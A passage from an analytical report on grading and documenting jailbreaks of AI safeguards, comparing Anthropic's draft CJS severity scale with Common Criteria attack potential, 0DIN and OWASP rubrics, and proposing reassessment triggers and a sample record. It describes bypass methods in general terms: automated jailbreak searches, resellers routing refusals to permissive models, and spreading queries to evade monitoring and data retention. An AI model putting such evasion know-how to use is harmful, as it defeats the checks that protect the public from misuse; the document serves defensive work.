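Two rules limit the arithmetic. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Without this rule, a famous trick that works at the first attempt on dozens of tasks could collect points on the other three axes while giving attackers nothing they lacked. Mitchell describes an example at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and an SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0. (SQL injection is an old and well-known way of attacking databases.)

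The other rule is that assessors may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. An unreliable technique might reveal a new critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak might exploit something so basic to the model that the developer can't fix it soon, or it might become worse when combined with another open finding.

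The ban on lowering the level is meant for the final judgement. It prevents a developer from overruling an embarrassing total, but the developer can still score an axis too low. Capability gain is the most sensitive axis, since a zero there makes the other scores irrelevant.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in a widely used logging component. In its hypothetical, someone jailbroke a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, which no other tool or model could do. The jailbreak would have been severe, because it would have given the attacker a way into countless systems whose owners didn't know about the flaw. If someone jailbreaks a model into finding the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

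The idea predates the scale. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that an advanced capability today "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future".

By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are right. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the stop rule is in effect a general version of the defence it made then. That does not make the rule wrong, since a bypass that gives attackers only what they could get elsewhere adds little danger. But the rule depends heavily on what counts as available elsewhere, and the draft leaves that open to dispute.

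The baseline includes other AI models, and some, such as Grok 4.5, are easy to jailbreak. If assessors counted everything an easily jailbroken model can do as widely available, the least careful developer's weak safeguards would lower the severity grades of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. Anthropic did not need to count jailbroken models in June, because it said the other models required no bypass. A stricter version of the rule could count only what other models do without a jailbreak.

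The axis also gives the top score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or accelerate experts, which Anthropic contrasts with output that "only helps novices". Yet the safeguards against biological weapons described earlier exist mainly to stop novices from using a model to do what specialists can already do. An assessor who applied the cyber rubric unchanged to biology might give a low score to the help that those safeguards are supposed to prevent.

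### Severity compared with attack potential

The CJS scale and the Common Criteria attack potential score treat effort in opposite ways. A jailbreak that takes more work gets more points for attack potential, which makes it more likely to be residual, but it scores lower for ease or discoverability on the CJS scale. The CJS scale also adds points for consequences, which attack potential doesn't measure, so neither score can be calculated from the other.

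The hypothetical jailbreak scored 21 points for attack potential, enough to be residual against Moderate attackers. If it is universal and can produce expert-level attacks, it scores high for breadth and capability gain on the CJS scale. The work that went into finding it counts only towards discoverability, where it scores low. If the finished technique is a single prompt that works the first time, it also scores high for ease of weaponisation.

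| Jailbreak | Attack potential | CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, costly to find, still secret | High, so residual against Moderate attackers | High on three axes if it is easy to use, low on discoverability |
| The same jailbreak after someone publishes instructions | Close to zero for anyone who copies it, so exploitable | High on all four axes |
| Costly to find, but weaker models give the same output | High, so residual against Moderate attackers | CJS-0 |
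| Simple to find, and weaker models give the same output | Close to zero, so exploitable if it violates a requirement | CJS-0 |

Universal jailbreaks that are hard to produce should worry a developer most. They can be both residual and severe, and a developer that looked only at the residual label might leave them unfixed. Anthropic relies partly on universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 being hard to produce, but that difficulty lowers the severity rating on only one axis of the CJS scale, and it stops doing so once the technique is public.

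Unlike attack potential, the scale accounts for reliability and for the model's own contribution to the attack. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower for ease, and Anthropic measures ease by the human effort still needed after the model's contribution. But the scale has no axis for money, accounts or specialised equipment, and it doesn't specify an anticipated attacker. A developer can use it to decide which jailbreak to fix first, though they would still need a threat model and a measure of effort to decide whether a jailbreak is residual.

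A jailbreak's discoverability score depends partly on who found it. The same jailbreak scores zero if a trusted researcher keeps it private and gets the maximum score if a hobbyist posts it online. That is reasonable for deciding how fast to respond today, but less suitable for a permanent record, because a low score may depend only on one person continuing to keep the jailbreak private.

### Who does the grading

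Publishing a scale leaves open who applies it. An article in AI Frontiers argues that developers currently grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics that nobody outside the company has seen, and that a finding one developer rates as most severe might barely interest another. Developers also have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the article, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. He finds that developers listen but, despite these connections, contest the severity of what he reports.

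Anthropic's own terms partly confirm this. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for jailbreaks of the company's classifiers, bases rewards on an "internal grading rubric" for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Researchers who disagree with a grade can't check it against the rubric, and decisions are at the company's sole discretion.

Some secrecy can be justified, because a rubric for answers about biological weapons might have to list what a correct answer contains, and publishing it would reveal part of the answer. The AI Frontiers article proposes that developers publish only enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a finding qualifies as severe, drawing on existing standards such as BioTIER for biology. Researchers could also appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the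 company would publish how often this happened. In the longer term, the article favours having an outside organisation do the grading.

The article supports the CJS scale and calls on other developers to join in. The draft answers the complaint about private rubrics, at least for the cyber jailbreaks it covers, but not the complaint about self-grading. Anthropic has invited criticism from universities, civil society and governments. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale maintained by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and would rather see an established security body such as OWASP take it over. The author is a founding member of an OWASP project with similar aims, and acknowledges the bias.

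If Moussouris is right about Amazon's report, the Fable 5 case shows that outsiders can also overrate a jailbreak's severity. An independent grader might have rated the finding lower than the government did, and Anthropic's customers might not have lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Developers can therefore benefit from giving up control of the grades, because officials have little reason to trust a low grade from the company that wants to keep selling the model.

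Resilient Cyber also draws a warning from the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to the article, Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS. For years, US government agencies had to fix flaws by deadlines based on these scores. But the basic score reflects severity in the abstract, not whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, eventually replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure that takes such circumstances into account.

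The same gap exists in the CJS scale. Jailbreaks of a customer service chatbot and of an AI agent that controls a company's servers could get the same level, although the agent could do far more damage. Anthropic can't know how every customer uses its models, so each customer would have to adjust the level for its own use. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

### Other published rubrics

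0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* shows how differently a rubric can turn out when its authors have another purpose in mind. 0DIN, the testing firm that tried its known techniques on Fable 5, pays researchers for jailbreaks and ranks them with a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV and BM reflect how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects, RT how easily it adapts to different subjects, and FD how dangerous the output is. If each runs from 0 to 1, a jailbreak scores 7 when it works on every model and subject but yields nothing dangerous. It scores about 6 when it yields extremely dangerous answers on every subject but works on so few models that BV and BM are close to zero.

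The CJS scale would reverse that order. The harmless jailbreak would be CJS-0 under the stop rule, and the dangerous one would probably be near the top. 0DIN's order makes sense for a firm that wants to know which techniques threaten the most vendors. The four CJS axes measure how many tasks a technique works on, but not how many companies' models it works on. A jailbreak that also works on three competitors' models is a bigger problem than one that works on Fable 5 alone, and fixing Fable 5 would leave most of that problem unsolved.

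0DIN's rubric is also easier for outsiders to check. 0DIN publishes a pass mark of 70 per cent for its tests on particular dangerous subjects, and registered researchers can run their results through the test before submitting them. The test on weaponised anthrax detects technical details in the model's answer. Such a test gives the same text the same grade, whoever submits it, which a panel of experts can't guarantee. But detecting technical details doesn't establish that they are correct, and the score doesn't reflect whether the reader could have found them in a library.

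OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which Resilient Cyber's author helped to found, covers a wider range of flaws, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. It had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it, and its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies. It focuses first on AI agents, where it would be hardest to treat the chatbot and the server-controlling agent alike. If developers, regulators and security bodies each use their own scale, a jailbreak could be critical on one and negligible on another, and officials deciding whether to suspend a model would again have to decide whose judgement to trust.

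## How a residual vulnerability becomes exploitable

A residual vulnerability can become exploitable after the developer has compared the effort an attack needs with the effort the anticipated attacker can make. Somebody may publish a technique that makes the attack easier, or a group may appear with more skill, money or accounts than the threat model allowed for. The weakness stays listed as residual until someone repeats the comparison.

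### When a technique becomes public

The hypothetical jailbreak described earlier scored 21 points for attack potential, mostly because of the work needed to develop it. Suppose the person who found it posts complete instructions for using it online.

| Factor | Finding the jailbreak | Copying the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two weeks to a month: 4 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
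| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Access | About 50 accounts: 4 | A few accounts: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 21 | 1 |

The weakness was residual against Moderate attackers, and now even the weakest attacker on the scale can exploit it. The model, its classifiers and the threat model haven't changed since the day before. The label changed because the score measures the work an attacker still has to do, and the recipe saves them work that someone else has already done. For instance, whoever developed the jailbreak used the 50 accounts on failed attempts, which anyone copying the recipe can skip. Even a 35-point jailbreak would fall to 1 point if its recipe were as complete.

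A post that gives only the general idea of an attack does less damage, because a proficient person might still need two weeks, a few accounts and specialised tools to make it work. That attack scores 10 points, so the weakness would remain residual for a product that only has to resist Basic attackers. A developer that learns of a leak can test how much the post reveals by asking someone who has never seen the technique to reproduce it from the post.

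Selling a technique has much the same effect for the buyer. Google has observed attackers using underground markets that offer AI tools for phishing, malware and vulnerability research. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that some sellers pass off jailbroken public models as purpose-built hacking tools. Their customers need no skill at jailbreaking and may not know that the product depends on a jailbreak. An evaluator would have to compare the price with the anticipated attacker's budget, separately from the score.

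A developer can learn what to block from a public recipe, whereas a seller has reason to keep the technique secret. ENISA notes that an attack that takes a week to extract a smartcard's keys is useless if the card works only with an online system and the operator deactivates the keys within days of a reported loss. Similarly, a developer that blocks public jailbreaks within two days can disregard a recipe that takes a week to get working, but not one that takes an hour.

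### Cheaper ways to search

Attackers can also reduce the effort by automating the search for a bypass. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find which would make it reveal its internal reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign to copy the model's abilities. Even if 99.9 per cent had failed, about 12 would have worked, and one might have been enough. Others could use the same method to search for dangerous answers, such as help with weapons.

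*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack on defences that had withstood over 3,700 hours of human testing. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. When an attack is this hard to reproduce, the vulnerability it exploits can stay residual against novices, but only until someone packages the attack as a tool they can run.

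AI systems also let attackers recover quickly after a defender blocks them. Anthropic found that a group of suspected Russian spies had set up AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite any that was detected until it passed. These agents were evading antivirus software, not a model's safeguards, but if attackers can rework a blocked jailbreak in the same way, a patch that once added three weeks to their work might add only an afternoon.

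Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. It puts more weight on orchestration, which is roughly how well an attacker directs AI tools through a whole operation. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, but if the conclusion is right, evaluators who give an attack six points for needing an expert may overestimate its difficulty.

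### Changes to the safeguards

Developers sometimes make an attack easier by changing their own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they switched users to a less capable model about 85 per cent less often (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a similar change for cybersecurity, with about 60 per cent fewer interventions in an average coding session.

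If a developer narrows a classifier's safety margin to block fewer harmless requests, an old jailbreak that the wider margin stopped may start to work. Anthropic says its new safeguards are more precise, and a classifier that has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones won't necessarily have this problem, but the developer has to retry the old jailbreaks to find out. Anthropic commissioned outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though less severe ones could still exist.

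A weakness can also stop counting as a residual vulnerability if the developer decides to allow what the safeguard was blocking. Before Fable 5's withdrawal in June, Amazon's researchers had to bypass its safeguards to get results that mostly involved finding software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 lets users look for these vulnerabilities without a bypass, although Anthropic still diverts requests to write exploits to its Opus models.

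### Combined weaknesses

Several minor weaknesses can combine into a serious one. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in a country where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic traced it after a classifier blocked a request for help with research into making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The platform disguised its users' location and bought access under terms that stopped Anthropic from storing what they wrote. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities.

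None of these measures defeated the classifier, but together they made a refusal or a ban much less of a setback for the researchers. A developer that scored each gap separately could have judged all of them unimportant. Checking combinations is laborious, since 20 open weaknesses form 190 pairs. But if the developer considers only pairs, it can check a new weakness against just the 20 already on the list.

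### Stronger attackers and more capable models

Well-resourced groups have been misusing AI models since at least 2025. That year, Anthropic found that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic later reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 life sciences research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped to develop weapons.

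The largest case concerned copying Claude. According to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The activity peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. The hypothetical jailbreak used up about 50 accounts, and an operation of this size could easily absorb that loss. If a label depends on attackers running out of accounts, a developer should reconsider it in light of evidence like this, even though a company that wants to copy a model may have no interest in weapons.

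This evidence does not show that such groups can defeat the strongest safeguards. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it described. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says this is because its classifiers block such work on stronger models. The absence of Fable cases fits that explanation, but Anthropic may also have missed some.

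A more capable model can also make a residual vulnerability exploitable, as the bird flu case illustrates. Anthropic estimated that the two models gave mainly clerical help, so their lighter safeguards did little harm. If Anthropic put equally light safeguards on a model with expert-level skill in biology, the same researcher could get far more help for the same effort. Groups that would not spend $5,000 to bypass a weak model's safeguards might readily spend it to bypass a strong model's, so the developer would have to anticipate them.

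States are the attackers most likely to exceed the threat model for theft of model weights. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, December 2026) relayed a Financial Times story that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. If this is the RAND scale described earlier, both could still lose their weights to a leading state's hackers. Anthropic had already excluded such attackers from its ASL-3 security standard. The weakness counts as residual under that standard only because of this exclusion, and it would be exploitable in practice if a state decided that the weights were worth stealing.

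### How a developer would notice

Account monitoring can reveal someone who keeps triggering the classifiers, but it is less useful against an operation spread over many accounts. A stolen API key (a credential that lets software use the model) makes detection harder still, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic reports that one criminal used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

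To connect requests across time and accounts, the developer has to store them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since the launch of Fable 5, the company has required business customers who use its most capable models to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days. It then deletes them unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Staff can read conversations only in limited cases, such as after a flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Stored data also lets the developer check whether anyone has already used a newly reported jailbreak.

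A 30-day storage period is short compared with the months that some of the weapons projects Anthropic worries about could take. If an attacker spread 60 queries evenly over 90 days, only about 20 would be in storage at any time, unless earlier ones had looked suspicious enough to keep.

Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without any data retention, according to Anthropic's policy page *Covered Models*, though Anthropic can withdraw this option in response to misuse. In September 2026, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a longer-term replacement that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, where automated systems look for signs of misuse. The alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay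 in your cloud*.

That arrangement works for a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would be much weaker if the customer were a front for the attacker, like the reseller platform. Anthropic chooses which customers are eligible, and its classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to them. But its staff may see fewer examples of how real attackers behave, and they need those examples to check whether the threat model is still right.

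A developer may first learn of a leak or sale from outside sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These reporting channels help only if the people who find jailbreaks report them.

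A developer can use monitoring to check its threat model by comparing the limits it assumed for attackers with the largest values it has observed. If it assumed that attackers can open at most ten accounts and persist for at most three months, a single group with 40 accounts or a six-month campaign would disprove the assumption. Finding no such group is much weaker evidence that the assumption is right, because the strongest attackers are the hardest to catch.

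### Repeating the assessment

Certification bodies have had to deal with assessments that go out of date. CSEC tells evaluators to search public vulnerability databases for known flaws in a product's components, and to search again if 30 days or more pass before the final version of their report. This reduces the chance of missing a new vulnerability before certification, but the rule does not require repeated searches once the product is in use.

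Under ENISA's rule for smartcards, when evaluators first apply a new type of attack, they include in its score the time and expertise that went into inventing it. After a date that the certification body sets, they stop counting this work, even for products that nobody has attacked in this way before. An unchanged card design can therefore score lower in a later evaluation.

The ENISA rule would suit jailbreaks, since a developer could stop counting the work of inventing a technique as soon as it became public. CSEC's 30 days would be too long, because Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and a developer may update its classifiers several times in a month. It makes more sense to tie most reassessments of AI safeguards to events than to dates.

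| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes, leaks or sells a technique | The effort needed to copy it |
| A new tool or AI model makes searching easier | The time and expertise assumed for every attack it could help with |
| The developer changes a classifier, a feature or the rules on access | Every known jailbreak, on the new version |
| A new weakness comes to light | Its combinations with the weaknesses already known |
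| A model gains a dangerous capability | What the safeguards must block, and who would want to bypass them |
| Monitoring finds an attacker who exceeds an assumption | The threat model, and every label that depends on that assumption |

Much of this work does not require new red-teaming. A developer can save every jailbreak it knows of and automatically test each new version of the safeguards against them. Changes in the threat model need human judgement, but they should be rarer. Scheduled reviews are still worthwhile because the developer may see no sign of a private sale.

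### When there is no quick fix

When a weakness has become exploitable and can't be repaired soon, the developer can restrict who uses the dangerous capability. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. It came to favour this approach in biology partly because some state-supported researchers had used Claude to study toxins largely without triggering its classifiers. Anthropic had designed those classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons. Since a classifier can't reliably judge a user's intentions, Anthropic concluded that only trusted users should have its most advanced biological capabilities. This shuts out legitimate researchers who aren't in the programme, and someone could still get access by stealing a trusted user's credentials.

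Blocking more requests is faster than developing a more precise safeguard, so a developer can use it as a temporary measure while working on one. Anthropic did this after the Amazon report and relaxed its cyber safeguards two months later with Fable 5.1.

The developer can also withdraw the feature that makes the attack possible. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing a conversation's history in a way that people had used to copy Claude's reasoning. To limit disruption, it left existing accounts unaffected until future model releases. The technique was already public, so until then anyone who has an old account, or can buy or steal one, can still exploit the weakness.

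## How residual vulnerabilities are documented

A developer can reassess a residual vulnerability only if somebody recorded it, along with the assumptions behind classifying it as residual. Common Criteria has detailed rules for how evaluators report this to certification bodies. AI developers publish long documents about their safeguards but organize them by model or type of risk, so it is hard to follow a single bypass from discovery to repair.

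### What Common Criteria evaluators record

The evaluator of a product writes an evaluation technical report for the certification body. Under Common Criteria, this report must list every exploitable and residual vulnerability the evaluator found, with five details about each:

- its source, such as a publication or the evaluation task that brought it to light
- the security requirements it violates
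- a description
- whether it is exploitable or residual in the operational environment
- the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack needs, with the points for each

The points for each factor are the most useful detail if circumstances change, because the total alone isn't enough to rescore the attack. In the earlier example of an expert who modifies a tool from the internet, the attack scored 12 points, 4 of them for specialised equipment. If somebody later publishes the modified tool, a reader can subtract those 4 points and see that the attack now scores at most 8, which is within reach of a Basic attacker.

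The points may be rough, however, because evaluators can classify a weakness as residual without testing it, and they need to calculate attack potential only when they doubt whether an attack falls within the required level. The five details don't show whether the points came from a test or an educated guess.

Evaluators keep a separate list of potential vulnerabilities they set aside because something in the product's environment blocks the attack, and they explain each decision. AI developers would benefit from a similar list. Suppose a developer sets aside an attack that involves retraining the model because no customer has access to the weights. If the developer later lets a bank run the model on the bank's own servers, it could see from the list that it should reassess that attack.

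Evaluators must describe each penetration test in enough detail for a colleague to repeat it and get an equivalent result. These instructions go in a document separate from the technical report, which only summarises the testing so that other evaluators and the authorities can understand the approach, the configurations tested and the overall results.

Buyers normally see a shorter document, the certification report. No Common Criteria rule found so far requires it to repeat the list of residual vulnerabilities. A buyer can tell from a pass that the evaluator found nothing exploitable at the required level, but not how close the product came to failing. A product whose easiest known attack scores 10 points and one with no known weaknesses can both pass at the Basic level.

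### The Swedish next-band rule

A 2022 instruction from CSEC, the Swedish certification body, lets evaluators report only the residual vulnerabilities in the band of attack potential just above the one the product must resist. For a product that must resist Basic attackers, they must report weaknesses that require Enhanced-Basic attack potential but can leave out those that require Moderate or higher. The Common Criteria manual published six months later sets no such upper limit.

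CSEC's reason is that evaluators rarely recognise the most difficult weaknesses, and that the evaluation method tends to leave out attacks two or more difficulty bands beyond the anticipated attacker's ability. On this view, the rule loses little information, because a longer list would be incomplete anyway.

That is reasonable if attacks get easier slowly, but one new tool can move a weakness down two bands. Suppose a product must resist Basic attackers, and an expert with specialised tools can break it in a month, using public information and unlimited access. The attack scores 4 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 14 is just inside the Moderate band, so the evaluator can leave the weakness out. Somebody then releases a tool that a proficient person can run on an ordinary computer. Even if the attack still takes a month, it now scores only 7 points, and the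 product would fail because of a weakness that was never listed as residual.

The rule also omits more when the developer plans for a weaker attacker. The hypothetical 21-point jailbreak is in the High band, so it belongs on the list for a model that must resist Moderate attackers. For a model that must resist only Basic or Enhanced-Basic attackers, the evaluator could leave it out. If someone then published complete instructions, the jailbreak would fall to 1 point in either case, and a developer whose evaluator had left it out would have no record of it.

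CSEC's reasoning doesn't apply to a jailbreak that has already worked, because the evaluator knows about it and saves very little effort by not recording it. An AI developer could follow CSEC's rule for weaknesses it only suspects, but record every bypass that has worked, whatever its score.

CSEC has another reporting rule that AI developers could adopt more easily. Evaluators must name the vulnerability databases they searched, and should report their search terms and their criteria for dismissing results. If developers described their searches for jailbreaks in the same way, readers could see which methods nobody had tried.

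### System cards and risk reports

AI developers mostly describe their safeguards in system cards, which cover one model or a few related ones. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover several models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter thezvi describes the August 2026 edition as divided by type of risk, threat model and AI model, with an account of the safeguards and the overall level of risk. This suits readers who want to know how dangerous the models are, but someone tracking one jailbreak would have to look in several places.

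These documents also go out of date quickly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the risk reports appear every three to six months. The August edition came out on 14 August but covered events only up to 15 July. A jailbreak discovered on 16 July would first appear in the next edition, four to seven months later, unless Anthropic announced it elsewhere.

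Developers can correct a system card soon after publishing it. According to a change log dated two days after publication, the earlier text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the initial version of one set of safeguards. The change log for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card had six entries by 29 September, but none described a new jailbreak or a change in the status of a known one.

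An outdated assumption can make a published risk rating wrong. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, explains that Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to describe the same gap.

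Anthropic knows who its contractors are, so the gap was less serious than leaving the filters off for the public. But if Anthropic had labelled any weakness residual on the assumption that this classifier was running, the label would have been unjustified for those chats. A record of that assumption and when it was last checked might have helped Anthropic notice the gap sooner.

Anthropic removes some passages from the public versions of its reports. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it says it removes text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text that would not benefit the public enough if published. An internal team that challenges the company's reasoning can read the full text, as can technical employees and some outside reviewers.

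One such reviewer is METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, draws on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. METR's review concerns models that automate AI research, so it doesn't establish whether the report's account of jailbreaks is sound. The Next Web reports that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had not asked for an outside audit of the report's August edition.

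The table compares the information these documents give for checking whether a weakness is really residual. It includes Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards.

| | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | Anthropic's 2026 risk reports | Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated attacker | Novices seeking known pathogens; for cyberattacks, both well-resourced groups and smaller operations | For theft of the weights, most attackers except sophisticated insiders and those with state backing | People with basic technical backgrounds |
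| Effort of known bypasses | Computing time for part of an automated search | Evidence on how available universal jailbreaks are and on their repair | A forecast of how often public universal jailbreaks will be available |
| Unresolved findings | New jailbreaks, with the fixes still under test | A classifier gap and a redacted incident, both in August | An expectation that new vulnerabilities will emerge |
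| Redactions | A public summary replaces a longer internal report | Some passages removed | Detailed threat models withheld |
| Outside review | Five organisations tested the safeguards | METR reviewed one section in February; no audit requested in August | Outside specialists advised on threats |

All three describe the attacker in words, without giving a budget or a number of hours. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it considers whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack needs. These are close to the Common Criteria factors. But the card covers attackers ranging from small operations to well-resourced groups, so a reader can't tell which ones the safeguards must stop and which ones are strong enough that a bypass would count as residual.

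OpenAI's internal threat models are more detailed than the ones it publishes. For biological misuse, it developed three scenarios with different pathogens and attackers, which it uses to test its safeguards. It shared this material only with selected outsiders because the details could help someone cause harm. As with Anthropic's unpublished threat models, this is a weaker reason for withholding each attacker's assumed skill and resources than for withholding the rest of the material.

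The Astra card also gives few details about known jailbreaks. OpenAI is still testing its fixes for the jailbreaks its own testers found, but the card doesn't include how many there were, how long each took to find, or whether any variants still work. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 did include roughly how quickly government testers found jailbreaks.

OpenAI probably has much of the missing information. It tracks the problems outside testers find and whether it has fixed them, and it keeps old jailbreaks to try on new models. The card's section on safeguards summarises an internal report that OpenAI's leadership used when deciding to release Astra. Outsiders who haven't seen that report can't tell whether it lists each weakness separately or gives only a general assessment.

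Test scores in a card can't replace such entries. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Because SecureBio chose the requests, the other 17.1 per cent may include some that OpenAI deliberately allows. A reader would have to know which ones violated OpenAI's own requirements before counting them as vulnerabilities. It would also help to know how harmful the answers were, because the answers SecureBio got from GPT-5.6 Sol had varied considerably.

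### A sample record

The example record below is for the hypothetical 21-point jailbreak. Here, the jailbreak unblocks cyberattacks, and the developer has promised to resist Moderate attackers. The last column shows what the developer could publish while the weakness is still open.

| Field | Entry | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard and version | Cyber classifier 4.2, hosted service | Yes |
| Source | The developer's red-teaming, September 2026 | Yes |
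| Requirement violated | Block the automatic generation of exploits | Yes |
| Description | Universal jailbreak that works on about 3 in 10 attempts; prompts in a separate restricted file | Only that it is universal |
| Effort to find | Time 4, expertise 6, knowledge 3, access 4, equipment 4: total 21 | Total only |
| Effort to copy | 1 point with complete instructions | Yes |
| Conditions assumed | Technique and safeguard details not public; weights secure; accounts suspended after ten failures | All but the suspension limit |
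| Evidence | Three experts worked separately; two succeeded, after 17 and 24 days, and one gave up after 30 | Yes |
| Severity | CJS-3 under the July 2026 draft | Yes |
| Compensating measures | Staff review flagged conversations daily and can switch off exploit-related help | In general terms |
| Label | Residual against Moderate attackers | Yes |
| Owner | Head of cyber safeguards, with a named deputy | Job title only |
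| Review date | 15 October 2026, or the next classifier version if sooner | Yes |
| Reclassification trigger | A leak of the technique or safeguard details, or a test success with less time, skill, equipment or fewer accounts | In general terms |

The source, requirement, description, label and effort come from the Common Criteria list. That list has no owner or review date because an evaluator's report describes a product at one moment. An AI developer needs both, because it may change its classifiers within weeks and no certification body will remind it to recheck the jailbreak.

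A drop of one level in any of the five scores would make this jailbreak exploitable, so the developer can write one reclassification trigger for each factor, such as a tester succeeding within a fortnight or with fewer than ten accounts. These triggers are more useful than a vague promise to reconsider the label when circumstances change.

The record includes how much effort it takes to copy a jailbreak, because this shows how bad a leak would be. A jailbreak whose difficulty falls from 21 points to 1 after publication needs a faster response plan than one that still takes two weeks of skilled work. The developer should prepare that plan while the jailbreak is still secret, for example by deciding who can switch off the affected feature at the weekend.

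Compensating measures are easy to count twice. Account suspensions already add points for access, since an attacker loses about 50 accounts while developing the jailbreak. Listing them again as a compensating measure would make the weakness look better contained than it is. This field should include only measures that still work after the jailbreak succeeds, such as reviewing conversations.

The severity entry identifies the draft of the CJS scale used for grading, because the jailbreak will need regrading if the companies behind the scale change its scoring. The entry would also need revision if a widely available model could produce the same attacks.

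The success rate is another addition to the Common Criteria list. A jailbreak that works on 3 in 10 attempts fails 70 per cent of the time, so a tester who tries the saved prompts once against a new classifier and gets a refusal has learned little. If attempts are independent, the tester needs to see nine failures in a row before the chance of an unchanged jailbreak producing them falls below 5 per cent. A developer that recorded only that the jailbreak works, and not how often, might close the entry after too few attempts.

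Recording every minor jailbreak in this much detail would be excessive. A developer could log harmless ones automatically and write full entries only for those that violate a requirement, with one entry per technique rather than per prompt.

### The risk of leaks

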